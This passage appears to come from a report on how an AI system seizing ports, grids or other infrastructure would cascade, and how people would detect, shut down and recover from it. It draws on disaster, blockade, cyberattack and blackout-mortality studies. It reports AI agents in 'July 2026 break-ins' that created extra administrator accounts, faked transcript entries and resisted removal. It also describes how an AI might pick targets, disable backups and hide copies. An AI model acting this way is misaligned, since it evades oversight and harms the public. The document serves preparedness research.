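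In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat studied smaller shocks to American companies. The shocks were 41 natural disasters between 1978 and 2013, each of which lasted less than a month and did at least $1 billion of damage. They matched suppliers to customers using a US accounting rule that requires a listed company to name any customer that provides more than 10% of its sales. They left out pairs within 300 kilometres of each other to avoid counting customers that the same disaster had damaged.

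Barrot and Sauvagnat found that when a disaster struck a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points. Each dollar of sales the supplier lost was associated with about $2.40 of lost sales at its customers. The damage came almost entirely from suppliers whose products were hard to replace, as measured by their patents, their research spending and whether their goods traded on an open exchange. The customers' other suppliers also lost sales, though no disaster had hit them, because a factory waiting for one part stops ordering the rest.

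The accounting rule mostly identifies small suppliers that depend on a big customer, so the results may not apply to a large supplier with many customers. The study also located each company by its headquarters, which may be far from the factory that flooded. That error would tend to understate the effect.

In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, Barrot and Sauvagnat suggest that their results also apply to other shocks to a single firm, such as a strike or a change of management. A seizure by an AI system is arguably more like a strike than a flood, since it can stop a factory without damaging its machines. A supplier that reopened within days would probably cause much smaller losses than these, because many of the firms in both studies had buildings and equipment to repair.

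### A six-day blockage: Suez, 2021

On 23 March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given*, 400 metres long, ran aground across the Suez Canal and blocked it for six days. About 12% of world trade normally passes through the canal. The shipping publication Lloyd's List estimated that the blockage held up more than $9 billion of goods a day. News reports often give that figure as the cost of the blockage, but nearly all the goods eventually arrived. The losses came from the delay, and included spoiled food, idle ships and production that factories never made up.

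More than 400 ships were waiting when the canal reopened, and the last of them passed through five days later. Ports in Europe then had to handle too many ships at once, which delayed some deliveries for several more weeks. The *Ever Given* did not reach Rotterdam until the end of July, because the canal authority held the ship until its owners agreed to pay compensation.

The damage stayed small because most customers had enough stock for an extra week or two, and shipowners who expected a longer wait could go around southern Africa, which adds at least a week but needs nobody's permission.

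### A blockage of nine months: Hormuz, 2026

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. *Food security implications of armed conflict in the Middle East* (2026), from the German research institute IDOS, reports that shipments through the strait fell close to zero within days of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, because Iran attacked ships and threatened to attack more. Oil rose from about $60 a barrel in January to around $100 in March.

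*The cost of closing the Strait of Hormuz*, a 2026 brief from Germany's Kiel Institute by Hinz, Mahlkow and colleagues, models the effects of the closure, which blocked about a fifth of the world's oil and a quarter of its liquefied natural gas. It argues that standard trade models underestimate the harm because they leave out a bottleneck in the chain from gas to fertiliser to food.

Manufacturers use natural gas to make hydrogen, combine it with nitrogen from the air to make ammonia, and turn much of the ammonia into urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser. The closure trapped fertiliser made in the Gulf and deprived fertiliser factories elsewhere of Gulf gas. *Chokepoint*, from the US research institute CSIS, reports that 83% of the LNG passing through the strait in 2024 went to Asia, and that Indian manufacturers were already cutting urea output ahead of the monsoon planting season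 in June.

A rise in the price of gas increases food costs much more for poor families who buy grain than for people in rich countries who buy bread. Suppose gas accounts for 70% of the cost of fertiliser, fertiliser for 15% of the cost of growing wheat, and wheat for 10% of the price of a loaf. If gas doubles in price, fertiliser rises by 70%, wheat by about 10% and bread by about 1%. A family that mills its own grain pays the full 10% more, and already spends most of its income on food. If farmers can't get enough fertiliser at a price they can afford, harvests shrink and the price of grain has to rise even further, until some people eat less. Accordingly, Hinz and colleagues find that the bottleneck does the most damage in the world's poorest countries.

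This chain had few buffers. Many governments keep emergency stocks of oil, but FoodNavigator's *Iran conflict* (2026) notes that fertiliser has no strategic reserves. It also quotes Joseph Glauber of the International Food Policy Research Institute as saying that every alternative route was prohibitively expensive. DW cites a UN trade agency's figure of 1.33 million tons of fertiliser exported through the strait each month, and suggests that a 30-day closure could be enough to cause shortages. The UN's food agency gave a higher figure for the stalled trade, three to four million tonnes a month, which also includes cuts in production.

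Fertiliser prices rose by 10% to 30% in the early weeks, though they remained about 40% below their level after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. New Food, a trade magazine, later put urea at about 36% above its pre-war price. These increases fit the first step in the Kiel model. They are not evidence for or against its forecast for food, because using less fertiliser in spring doesn't reduce the harvest until months later. Food was also cheaper at the start of this crisis than in 2022. Modelling for the Food Security Portal suggests that other governments' actions, especially restrictions on fertiliser exports, can change prices significantly.

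Cereal prices rise as much as 81% above their 2020 level in the most severe scenario of a separate study for the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). Because the baseline is 2020 rather than just before the war, the figure does not isolate the effect of the closure. It is also the top of a range, so it is a poor forecast.

Shipping has not recovered. Traffic picked up in June after the United States and Iran reached an interim deal, but Stephen N R noted in *Hormuz traffic hits post-war high, uncertainty persists* that the main channel was still closed and the two sides still disagreed about tolls. Iran attacked more ships later that month. Traffic then revived briefly before the ceasefire collapsed.

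| Date in 2026 | Ships crossing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 85 to 138 a day, depending on who counts | hormuz.now, EconoTimes |
| 24 June | 70, about half the peacetime level | Geo News |
| 10 September | 7, against a ten-day average of 15 | Al-Monitor |
| 6 October | 7 carrying commodities, the fewest since 23 July | The National |
| Week to 22 October | 3.1 a day | hormuz.now |
| Early December | 6% of the pre-war level | EconoTimes |

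The June figure comes from Geo News' *Hormuz traffic sees sharp uptick but not back to normal* (2026). The autumn figures come from Al-Monitor's *Hormuz shipping traffic falls to single digits, data shows* (2026), The National's *Hormuz traffic hits lowest level in two months as tanker attacks surge* (2026) and the tracking site hormuz.now's *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?* (2026). The latest is from EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). The rows cover different kinds of ship, and most leave out ships that cross with their tracking signals off, so true traffic is probably somewhat higher. Even so, the strait was clearly emptier nine months after the war began than it had been in June.

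Shipowners stayed away from the Strait of Hormuz mainly because they might lose a ship, which is why even the interim deal brought back only about half of the traffic. The closure has lasted through a logical dependency, in this case shipowners' decisions about risk, rather than a physical one such as wreckage blocking the strait. An AI system that took over a port's computers could not threaten tankers with missiles, and people could retake the port far sooner than anyone has reopened Hormuz. But if the system had falsified cargo records or steered a crane into a ship, captains might be slow to trust the port again, which would be a milder form of the same problem.

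### The attacks on supermarket refrigeration

In the autumn of 2026, hackers destroyed food across Europe by taking control of the equipment that kept it cold. The first wave came on the night of 11 to 12 October in France. According to CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a notice from the French government's cybersecurity response team, the attackers reached refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites and changed their defrost settings. A freezer normally warms its coils briefly to melt the ice on them, but these freezers kept heating them.

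ABC News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports temperatures of 50°C for about six hours. Stores threw away fresh and frozen goods, and at least 15 sites had fires. The targets included most of France's large supermarket chains, several small butchers, an abattoir and some food factories. CERT-FR links the same attack to attempts on small hydroelectric plants, where the effects were moderate.

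The cost is uncertain. The Intermarché chain reported losses of tens of millions of euros in one day, while Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026) cites a French broadcaster's estimate of several million for the whole attack. A butcher near Antwerp hit in the second wave estimated that €15,000 of meat was ruined, according to Move the Needle's *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026). If the 700 French sites each lost that much, the total would be about €10 million. Not all the supermarkets lost everything, but most stock far more than a butcher, so the total was probably above the broadcaster's estimate.

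The second wave began on the night of 1 to 2 November. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports more than 50 affected stores in Belgium and smaller numbers in Sweden, Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) adds Portugal, Italy, Finland, Germany and Romania. That week somebody also tried to heat the French blood service's cold stores, but staff stopped the attack before it damaged any blood.

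France blames the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. CERT-FR's evidence is circumstantial but varied. The attackers used servers from which someone was also probing industrial equipment with the unit's known methods. They used a scanning tool that the unit favours and left traces of Farsi, and a propaganda outlet associated with the unit publicised the attack the next day. Traces of a language are easy to fake, but shared servers are harder to fake. Iran's foreign ministry called the accusation malicious and baseless, according to Xinhua's *L'Iran rejette les accusations françaises d'implication dans une cyberattaque* (2026).

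The French finding doesn't cover the November wave. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) makes clear that it doesn't cover the attack on the blood service either. Belgium's cybersecurity agency told Martin that it might never identify the attackers.

No public evidence shows that an AI system carried out either wave. CERT-FR doesn't mention AI. The Belgian agency said it was worried about criminals' growing use of AI but did not know whether AI had played any part here. The attackers may not have needed it, since CERT-FR reports that Shahid Kaveh has had scripts for finding and controlling industrial equipment since at least June 2024. The controllers were also easy targets because many were discontinued models that no longer received security updates, and their owners had left them reachable from the internet.

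These attacks are still the closest real parallel to an AI system controlling equipment for one night. They caused a common-mode failure at 700 sites but no cascade. About 93% of French supermarkets kept working, so shoppers could go elsewhere and the losses fell mostly on the affected shops and their insurers. An attack on the few large cold warehouses that supply a region's stores might have emptied shelves across the region at once.

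The hackers also destroyed a buffer. An attacker who spoils a shop's frozen food before stopping the lorries causes a shortage the same day.

### How long inventories last

Stocks have to last through the queue that follows a seizure as well as through the seizure itself. Suppose a port works at a share u of its capacity in normal times and an AI system stops it for T days. When it reopens, only the spare capacity is available to clear the backlog, which takes

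T × u / (1 − u)

days. A port running at 60% of capacity clears a three-day stoppage in four and a half days. A port at 90% needs 27 days, and a ship that arrives in the meantime has to wait behind the others. The last ships delayed by a weekend's seizure could then be a month later than the first. Port managers can shorten the queue by adding night shifts, sending ships to other ports or unloading urgent cargo first.

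Australia had a mild version of such a logistics failure in November 2023. The port operator DP World found an intruder in its network on a Friday and disconnected its systems, which stopped lorries from collecting or delivering containers at four large ports. When work resumed on the Monday, about 30,000 containers were waiting. The company cleared them in another week, and few Australians noticed any shortage.

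Panic buying can also empty stocks. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut its pipeline for five days after hackers locked its office computers. The region had enough petrol in storage to last much longer, but drivers rushed to fill up and thousands of filling stations ran dry. If the average car burns 25 litres a week and its 50-litre tank is half full, drivers who all fill up within a day or two buy an extra week's petrol in that time. An AI's seizure of a system can set off the same rush without cutting off any fuel, if people hear about it and expect a shortage.

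These cases suggest roughly how the effects of seizing one port, carrier or large supplier grow with time. Factories that hold only a few hours' worth of parts stop almost at once, as Toyota's did, but they can often make up a lost day with overtime. For most other goods, a stoppage of less than a week causes delays and extra cost but few shortages, if buyers don't panic and other routes stay open. In a stoppage of one to four weeks, shops and factories begin to run out of whatever they can't buy elsewhere. After about a month, the loss depends more on whether substitutes exist than on the size of stocks, and goods without substitutes, such as Gulf fertiliser, become scarce even for buyers who planned well.

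If people shut an AI system out within hours or days, it would rarely cause more than a week of disruption by blocking shipments alone. To cause more, it would have to destroy stock, damage equipment such as cranes, or corrupt records so badly that staff had to open containers to find out what was in them. A short delay could also cause lasting harm at certain times of year. A farmer who needs fertiliser in the second week of June gets little use from a shipment that arrives in July, so a ten-day delay at the wrong port could reduce the harvest, and farmers could not replant until the following year.

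## How an AI-caused cascade would differ from an accident

Most well-documented cascades began by accident. One caused by an AI system could be worse than an accidental one in some ways, because the system might choose its targets and interfere with repairs. It could be milder in other ways, because the system needs electricity, computers and communications to keep running and could lose them in a cascade it started.

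In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to oversee, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately works against people. Responders can end an accidental episode by separating the interacting systems, but in an adversarial one the AI system may adapt to whatever they do. No adversarial cascade has happened yet, so the evidence has to come from accidents, human attackers and the break-ins of July 2026.

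### Choice of targets

Well-chosen failures can do far more damage than random ones, as Hines and colleagues found in simulated power grids. There is no comparable evidence that an AI system would choose the most damaging targets. To do so, it would need to know which targets those were and have a reason to attack them.

An AI system might also attack several sectors at once, as human attackers did with NotPetya, which disrupted banks and ports on the same day. Accidents can be just as broad, as when the Texas freeze disabled gas facilities and power stations together. But it would be a coincidence if an accident disabled a backup just before the main supply. In Axios' *The Big One*, former US defence secretary Leon Panetta worries that attackers with AI tools might disable backup systems to delay recovery.

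Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because he sees no sense in using up the best tools on everything. This reasoning applies to attackers who have few such tools. An AI system that could easily find new security flaws would have less reason to save them, but each extra break-in would give someone another chance to notice the system.

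The AI system may also control too little to cause a cascade, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Nobody has reported that the July break-ins interrupted an essential service, and the attacks on French supermarket freezers caused no wider shortage. However, the July agents weren't trying to disrupt anything, so their case is only weak evidence about an AI system that was trying to cause disruption.

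### Copies of the same model

Organisations with no other connection may depend on the same AI model. Thapa and colleagues warn that a fault in a shared model, or in the data and software used to build it, could affect them all, and that a map of physical connections would not show the danger. Buying from several suppliers may not reduce this risk. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that products that look different may run on the same model or cloud service.

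Shared models could cause trouble even if every agent followed its instructions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes AI agents trading electricity on a hypothetical smart grid, where software adjusts supply and demand. It covers agents that copy one another and make prices swing, collude without an agreement, or develop their own ways of communicating, as well as markets that become chaotic.

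Suppose one model controls batteries in 100,000 homes, each charging at 5 kilowatts. If every battery starts charging when the price falls, demand jumps by 500 MW, as much power as large wind and solar plants withdrew in the last minute before the Iberian cascade began. Darius and colleagues worked from scenarios, not measurements from a real grid, so they could identify possible failures but not estimate how often they would happen.

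The July break-ins provide some evidence. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model, and they cooperated readily. But copies can also be easier to stop because they rely on the same things, and many of the attackers did stop at the same moment.

### What the AI system needs for itself

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. It could operate locally with fewer. Because the system would depend on this infrastructure, responders can contain it by cutting off its computers or connections. A system that plans ahead would also have a reason not to wreck the grid, since it needs the power.

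An AI system would depend on the infrastructure it disrupted, but how much this would restrain it is debatable. All but one of the main data centres in Spain and Portugal stayed on through the 2025 blackout, so an AI system running there could have kept operating after most phones in the affected area had run out of battery. One running in Virginia would not have needed the Iberian grid. An outage lasting months would be more dangerous to an AI system, because data centres need fuel, spare parts and maintenance staff.

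An AI may also have reason to keep the systems it has seized working. An AI seeking lasting power would have more reason to do this than one trying to finish a short-term task. But it could still damage them unintentionally, as the agents at OpenAI did when they overloaded the software store that carried their own messages.

### Interference with repairs and help from other AI systems

Human attackers have shown that an opponent can slow repairs. The hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 also damaged the devices that let staff operate switches remotely, and flooded a utility's phone lines so customers could not report outages. Crews restored power within hours, but the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later.

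The evidence on how hard AI systems are to remove is mixed. In July, the agents inside OpenAI created extra administrator accounts that staff had to remove, while those left at Hugging Face did little to resist. An AI system that never left its original computers would probably be easier to remove than the Ukrainian hackers were, but one that had prepared for removal could be much harder.

Responders would have their own AI systems. Wijk and colleagues relied on one to analyse the July transcripts, and it saved them a great deal of reading but made mistakes. Such systems could therefore shorten diagnosis considerably if people check the important findings by other means.

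Delegating repair to an AI system is riskier than delegating reading. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI system built to hunt down another might need to be as unconstrained as its target. People who had just lost control of one AI system might reasonably hesitate to give a second one the same access, and they might also have switched off the data centre it ran in.

### Detecting the episode and finding what it affected

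People can start to regain control only once they notice that they have lost it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research institute RAND, found that detection relies on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer, with little independent checking. It also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The report warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of many resources before anyone detects the danger.

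Staff can have good reason to ignore an alarm. Suppose an alarm sounds on 99% of the days when an AI system has seized control and on 1% of ordinary days. If a seizure happens on one day in 10,000, only about 1% of alarms are real. If a second, independent alarm with the same accuracy also sounds, the chance of a real seizure rises to about 50%. The second alarm adds much less if both rely on the same records, because the AI system might have altered those records.

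*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They had no earlier assessment of which systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model. Criminals caused the crisis in the scenario, but officials would face the same problems if an AI system had acted alone.

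Finding out what an AI system has touched may take longer than detecting it. After an ordinary fault, engineers can usually trust the surviving records, even if some are missing. The July agents faked some entries in their own transcripts, so investigators of a larger episode would need records from computers that the AI system could not have reached.

### Deciding who may act

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which participants advised an imaginary US president. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted water and power systems across the country, and nobody knew who was responsible. The scenario then moved forward a week, and participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were still spreading around the world.

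The participants advised preparing for conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but seeking China's help to lock down networks if an AI system had done it. They thought doing both would be very hard. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

In all four runs, participants doubted the government could carry out a wide shutdown. They did not know which equipment to unplug first or what harm unplugging it would do. They would have needed help from the companies that make and run the equipment, some of them foreign. They also said the United States had no plan for identifying and shutting down compromised systems.

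These results are useful evidence of gaps in preparation, but they don't show how well a shutdown would work, because nobody shut anything down. Current and former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. The scenario was also more severe than a contained episode. By Girven's count, RAND has run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, but repeating a scenario does not make the imagined attack more likely.

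Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that AI companies were also rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI incident. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, replied that US cybersecurity debates have assumed for thirty years that catastrophe is inevitable and the public will panic. Lawson objects that news media treat the scenario itself as evidence of a threat. That is a fair criticism of forecasts, but an exercise can still show that participants don't know whom to contact in an emergency.

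The power to act is spread among many organisations. A developer can stop its own model, a cloud company can cut off a customer, and a utility can disconnect its own equipment. Thapa and colleagues expect unclear responsibility between suppliers and operators to delay the response. Many companies also have weak internal controls. RAND cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies adopting AI reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

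Governments have made some preparations. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. CNAS (2025), a research institute, found that the US AI Action Plan left open questions about who has authority to do what. Chatham House, a British institute, suggests extending existing arrangements, such as the Financial Stability Board's procedures for coordinating countries in a financial crisis. Officials could use these without first negotiating a treaty.

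### The shutdown dilemma

Disconnecting an AI system that runs an essential service may also stop the service, and the harm is greater the more useful the system has become. Sienicki and Sienicki give this kind of dependence as one reason a simple off switch may not be enough.

Ireland's health service faced a similar choice on 14 May 2021, when it discovered that hackers were locking its computers. It switched off all its systems to stop the damage from spreading. That may well have been right, but it also took away systems that the hackers had not damaged, and hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments. The hackers handed over a key to unlock the data six days later, but staff needed until 21 September, about four months after the shutdown, to unlock every server.

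Whether to disconnect an AI system that may be out of control depends on the cost of disconnecting it, the damage it could do and the chance that the suspicion is correct. Suppose a water company suspects that it has lost control of the AI system that runs its pumps. Disconnecting the system would stop the pumps for a day and cost £10 million. If the suspicion is correct, leaving it connected during a day of investigation would cause £50 million of damage. Disconnecting is cheaper on average if the chance that the company has lost control is above 20%. If staff can run most of the pumps by hand, so that disconnecting costs only £2 million, the threshold falls to 4%.

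In both cases, two independent alarms would justify disconnection, but a single alarm with a 1% chance of being real would not. Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument on a national scale. Leaders should order a drastic measure only when the episode does about as much damage as the measure would, and they will be more willing to act if society can cope with the shutdown. Stocks of food and medicine could therefore help people contain an AI system, even though they do nothing to the system itself.

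Gruetzemacher also recommends different kinds of shutdown for accidental and adversarial episodes. Automatic cut-offs that reset quickly, like trading halts in markets, suit AI systems that are interacting badly by accident. Against an adversarial system, people should take deliberate steps of increasing severity and keep each in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. The steps run from isolating single machines, through shutting down data centres and networks, to cutting power across whole regions. A contained episode would rarely justify cutting regional power, which could easily do more harm than the AI system.

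Even switching off a data centre can disturb the grid. If a data centre that uses 500 MW disconnects at once, the grid has 500 MW of excess supply. Utility Dive's *Grid Resiliency* reports that the standards body NERC has ordered action on sudden losses of data-centre demand, and that PJM, a large US grid operator, has emergency approval to cut power to data centres in hot weather. PJM's approval is for power shortages, but the same equipment and procedures could help shut down a data centre gradually.

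Operators can avoid part of the dilemma by separating essential equipment before a crisis. CI Fortify, a programme that the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched in May 2026, encourages operators to disconnect their control equipment from office networks and outside companies in an emergency, so that essential services can continue (American Hospital Association, 2026). According to Cybersecurity Dive, they should prepare to work this way "for weeks to months". Disconnecting would protect a utility from an AI system that was still outside its control equipment. If the AI system had been installed inside that equipment, the utility would need another way to run the service.

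### Running services by hand

The obvious alternative is for people to run the systems by hand. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* advises operators to practise manual control and routinely test their backups and standby systems.

Manual work can keep a company running at reduced capacity. In March 2019, hackers locked computers across the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. Its smelters kept running with more manual work, and some retired employees came back to help. But a few days later, the division that makes shaped aluminium parts was still producing only about half its normal output.

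The number of trained people often limits how much of a system can be run by hand. Suppose a water company has 200 pumping stations that normally run automatically, and running one by hand takes two people on each of three daily shifts. Running them all would take 1,200 people. With 150 trained field workers, the company could staff only 25 stations. It could still supply the most important areas if it had decided in advance which stations to staff.

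Some tasks are too fast or complicated to do by hand. In 2024, Delta's staff could not match crews to thousands of delayed flights without their scheduling program. For these tasks, the best fallback is usually a simpler program that doesn't depend on the AI system, such as a grid company's old forecasting software.

Pendleton and colleagues want companies to make such preparations now, before AI is so deeply embedded that changing course becomes too expensive. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and exposed themselves to attacks they still struggle to prevent. The comparison is persuasive on cost, because a manual control is cheaper to keep than to reinstall. But the control is useful only if the company keeps enough people who know how to work it.

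### Trust in recovered machines and records

A service may be working again before anyone can rely on it. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends setting separate targets for restoring a service and for restoring confidence in its decisions. A program that passes its usual tests after an accident is probably safe to use, but passing is weaker evidence after a takeover because the AI system may have altered the program or the tests.

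Gruetzemacher warns that reconnecting too early could undo the recovery, because a copy of the AI system might still be running or start again. Restored computers should therefore begin in a restricted mode while staff check them. Replacing the hardware would provide much more certainty, but few organisations could afford to replace everything. A reasonable compromise is to replace the machines that control dangerous equipment and rebuild the others from clean copies.

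A random check that would reveal widespread accidental damage to records can miss a few deliberate changes. Suppose an AI system had access to a hospital group's one million patient records for three weeks, and staff then check 300 at random and find no errors. If a fault had damaged records at random, staff could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were wrong. But if the AI system had changed 20 particular records, the sample would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

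Staff could instead compare every record with a backup from before the seizure. If doctors had legitimately updated 5% of the records since then, that would leave 50,000 to check. At five minutes each, 50 clerks would need more than ten working days. Staff would also need to know when the seizure began in order to choose a backup that predates it. The hackers in Ireland had been inside the health service's network for eight weeks before anyone stopped them, and a backup from that period might have contained their changes.

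Nobody has measured how long it takes to restore trust in an essential service after an AI takeover. OpenAI's experience with its research cluster in July suggests that checking and rebuilding could easily take longer than the takeover itself. A hospital or utility would have less freedom to wait, so it would probably have to resume some work before it finished checking.

### The order of restoration

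Staff cannot restore everything at once, because some systems need others to be running first. Crowell, a US law firm, advises operators to look for recovery procedures that rely on office networks or on a supplier's licensing server, which confirms that a customer has paid for its software. A utility with a perfect backup of its control program might still be unable to start the program because the licensing server is offline.

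Recovery takes at least as long as the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Suppose a water company needs 6 hours to restore its communications, then 12 to rebuild its user accounts, 4 to reactivate its software licences, 10 to reload its control program and 8 to test the pumps. Recovery takes 40 hours, and extra staff help only if they can shorten one of these steps. If two systems each need the other to start, staff have to find a way to start one alone, as engineers do when they restart a power grid without outside power (a black start).

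A hidden copy of the AI system could force staff to restart the recovery. If the final tests have a one in four chance of finding a copy each time, and each discovery means repeating the whole 40-hour process, recovery takes about 53 hours on average. Staff can limit how much work they must repeat by checking each system before connecting the next, although every check leaves customers without water for longer.

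The quickest order for restoring systems may not be the one the public needs most. Gruetzemacher's priorities for a large emergency are government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains. Restoring the payment system first could help hospital patients sooner if suppliers cannot deliver medicine until they can take payments, even though a hospital might reasonably object to putting banks before its patients.

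## How a short disruption leaves lasting damage

A failure can affect people long after service returns to normal. Economists call this lasting harm *scarring*, which can include lost output, lost capacity or damaged health. Deaths during a power cut are permanent, while a region may replace a bankrupt company within a few years.

### Deaths

Officials usually count the dead by examining individual cases and listing those they can link to the disaster. This misses many indirect deaths, because a doctor who certifies a heart attack may not know that the patient had spent two days without heating. Researchers therefore also estimate *excess deaths*, the number of people who died minus the number who would normally have died. The estimate includes indirect deaths, but it cannot show which people the disaster killed.

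Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths in New York City during the August 2003 blackout with the number predicted by a statistical model, and found about 90 more than expected. The model used data from 1987 to 2005 and accounted for weather, seasons and long-term trends. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and deaths from disease rose by 25%. Fox News reports that 38 of the 90 deaths came from heart and circulatory conditions and 12 from accidents, and that the city had attributed only six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide poisoning. Pharmacies had closed, ambulances were slower, and medical equipment in people's homes had no power. According to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, 7.6% of the city's households include someone who uses such equipment.

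Texas officials counted 246 deaths from the February 2021 storm, nearly two-thirds of them from hypothermia (Svitek, 2022). The count included people who died as late as June. BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated 702 excess deaths in a single week. Its analysis used a model trained on weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019 and left out deaths from COVID-19. Karlinsky, one of the experts who reviewed that analysis, made a preliminary estimate of 814.

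Almost 70% of people on the main Texas grid lost electricity during the winter storm, for an average of 42 hours, according to The Texas Tribune's *Almost 70% of ERCOT customers lost power during winter storm, study finds* (2021). The cold would have killed some Texans even with the power on, but BuzzFeed News found no similar rise in deaths in neighbouring states that had the storm without widespread blackouts, which suggests that the loss of power mattered a great deal.

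| Place and year | Official deaths | Estimated excess deaths | Excess deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 6 | About 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | 246 | 702 (426 to 978) | 24 |
| Spain, 2025 | 7 | 167 (28 to 300) | 3 to 4 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 64 at first | 961 | About 290 |

The estimates cover two days in New York, three in Spain, a week in Texas and about six weeks in Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the grid. The hurricane also did other damage, so the blackout didn't cause all the deaths there. Even so, the death toll in the table seems to depend heavily on the weather and how long the power is off.

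The Spanish figure comes from *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026), which found no clear increase in deaths in Portugal. In Spain, the extra deaths were mainly among women aged 85 and over. Over a full week, the study's estimate fell to 72 excess deaths, with a range that included zero. This may be because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. An earlier Spanish study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 excess deaths over three days, but its range also included zero. The New York evidence is firmer, because Anderson and Bell found that the risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of August.

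Some deaths come weeks after a disruption. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found that death rates at Texas nursing homes that had lost power or water were higher in the third to fifth weeks after the storm. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* reports that in Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma in 2017, deaths were about 25% higher after seven days and 10% higher after 30 days. However, *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little change in mortality in the Tokyo area.

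An AI system that blacked out a region of 50 million people for a day might kill a few hundred of them in mild weather, even if it damaged no equipment. Officials might attribute only a small share of those deaths to the blackout.

### Lost output

A short interruption usually does little lasting harm to a national economy, while financial crises do much more. Spain's main employers' federation put the cost of the 2025 blackout at about €1.6 billion, roughly 0.1% of annual output, and the economy still grew that quarter.

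In *Growth Dynamics* (2008), Cerra and Saxena studied output after financial and political crises in 190 countries. They modeled each country's yearly growth using its usual growth rate, its growth in recent years, and whether it had just had a crisis. For output to return to its old path, an economy would have to grow faster than usual for a time. They found that growth generally returned to its usual rate without exceeding it, so output stayed below its old path. After civil wars, however, countries recovered part of the loss.

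*The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) puts the lasting loss at 5% of output after a balance-of-payments crisis (in which a country runs short of foreign currency), 10% after a banking crisis, and 15% after both together. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and grows by 2% annually. Without a crisis, it would produce about 122 after ten years. If a crisis cuts output by 10% and growth then returns to 2%, the economy would produce about 110 instead. Over the ten years, it would lose about 112, more than a full year's output at the starting level.

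These figures may exaggerate the damage. If a boom lifts output above a sustainable level before a crisis, a trend drawn through the boom years is too high, and some of the apparent loss is output that would not have lasted. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since banks can fail because people correctly expect slower growth.

Cerra and Saxena reply that countries do not typically have growth booms before crises, but they acknowledged in 2008 that they could not rule out reverse causation. Recessions that central banks deliberately caused to reduce inflation provide better evidence, because weak prospects did not cause them. Olivier Blanchard and colleagues found that output stayed lower after about two-thirds of these recessions.

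Other studies have found similar losses with different methods. In *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, Teulings and Zubanov showed that Cerra and Saxena's technique can mislead if the model is slightly wrong. They estimated the losses more directly, using 99 countries, and still found that a banking crisis reduced output by about 10%, with little sign of recovery. In *Estimating Hysteresis Effects in Times of Crises*, Cerra, Hakamada and colleagues (2025) put the average loss at 7.5%, and at 12% in advanced economies.

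The United States may be an exception. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, reviews several studies that found US output rebounded strongly after recessions, but reports that the rebound was very small elsewhere. There is therefore good evidence of a lasting loss of several percent after a banking crisis, but its exact size is uncertain.

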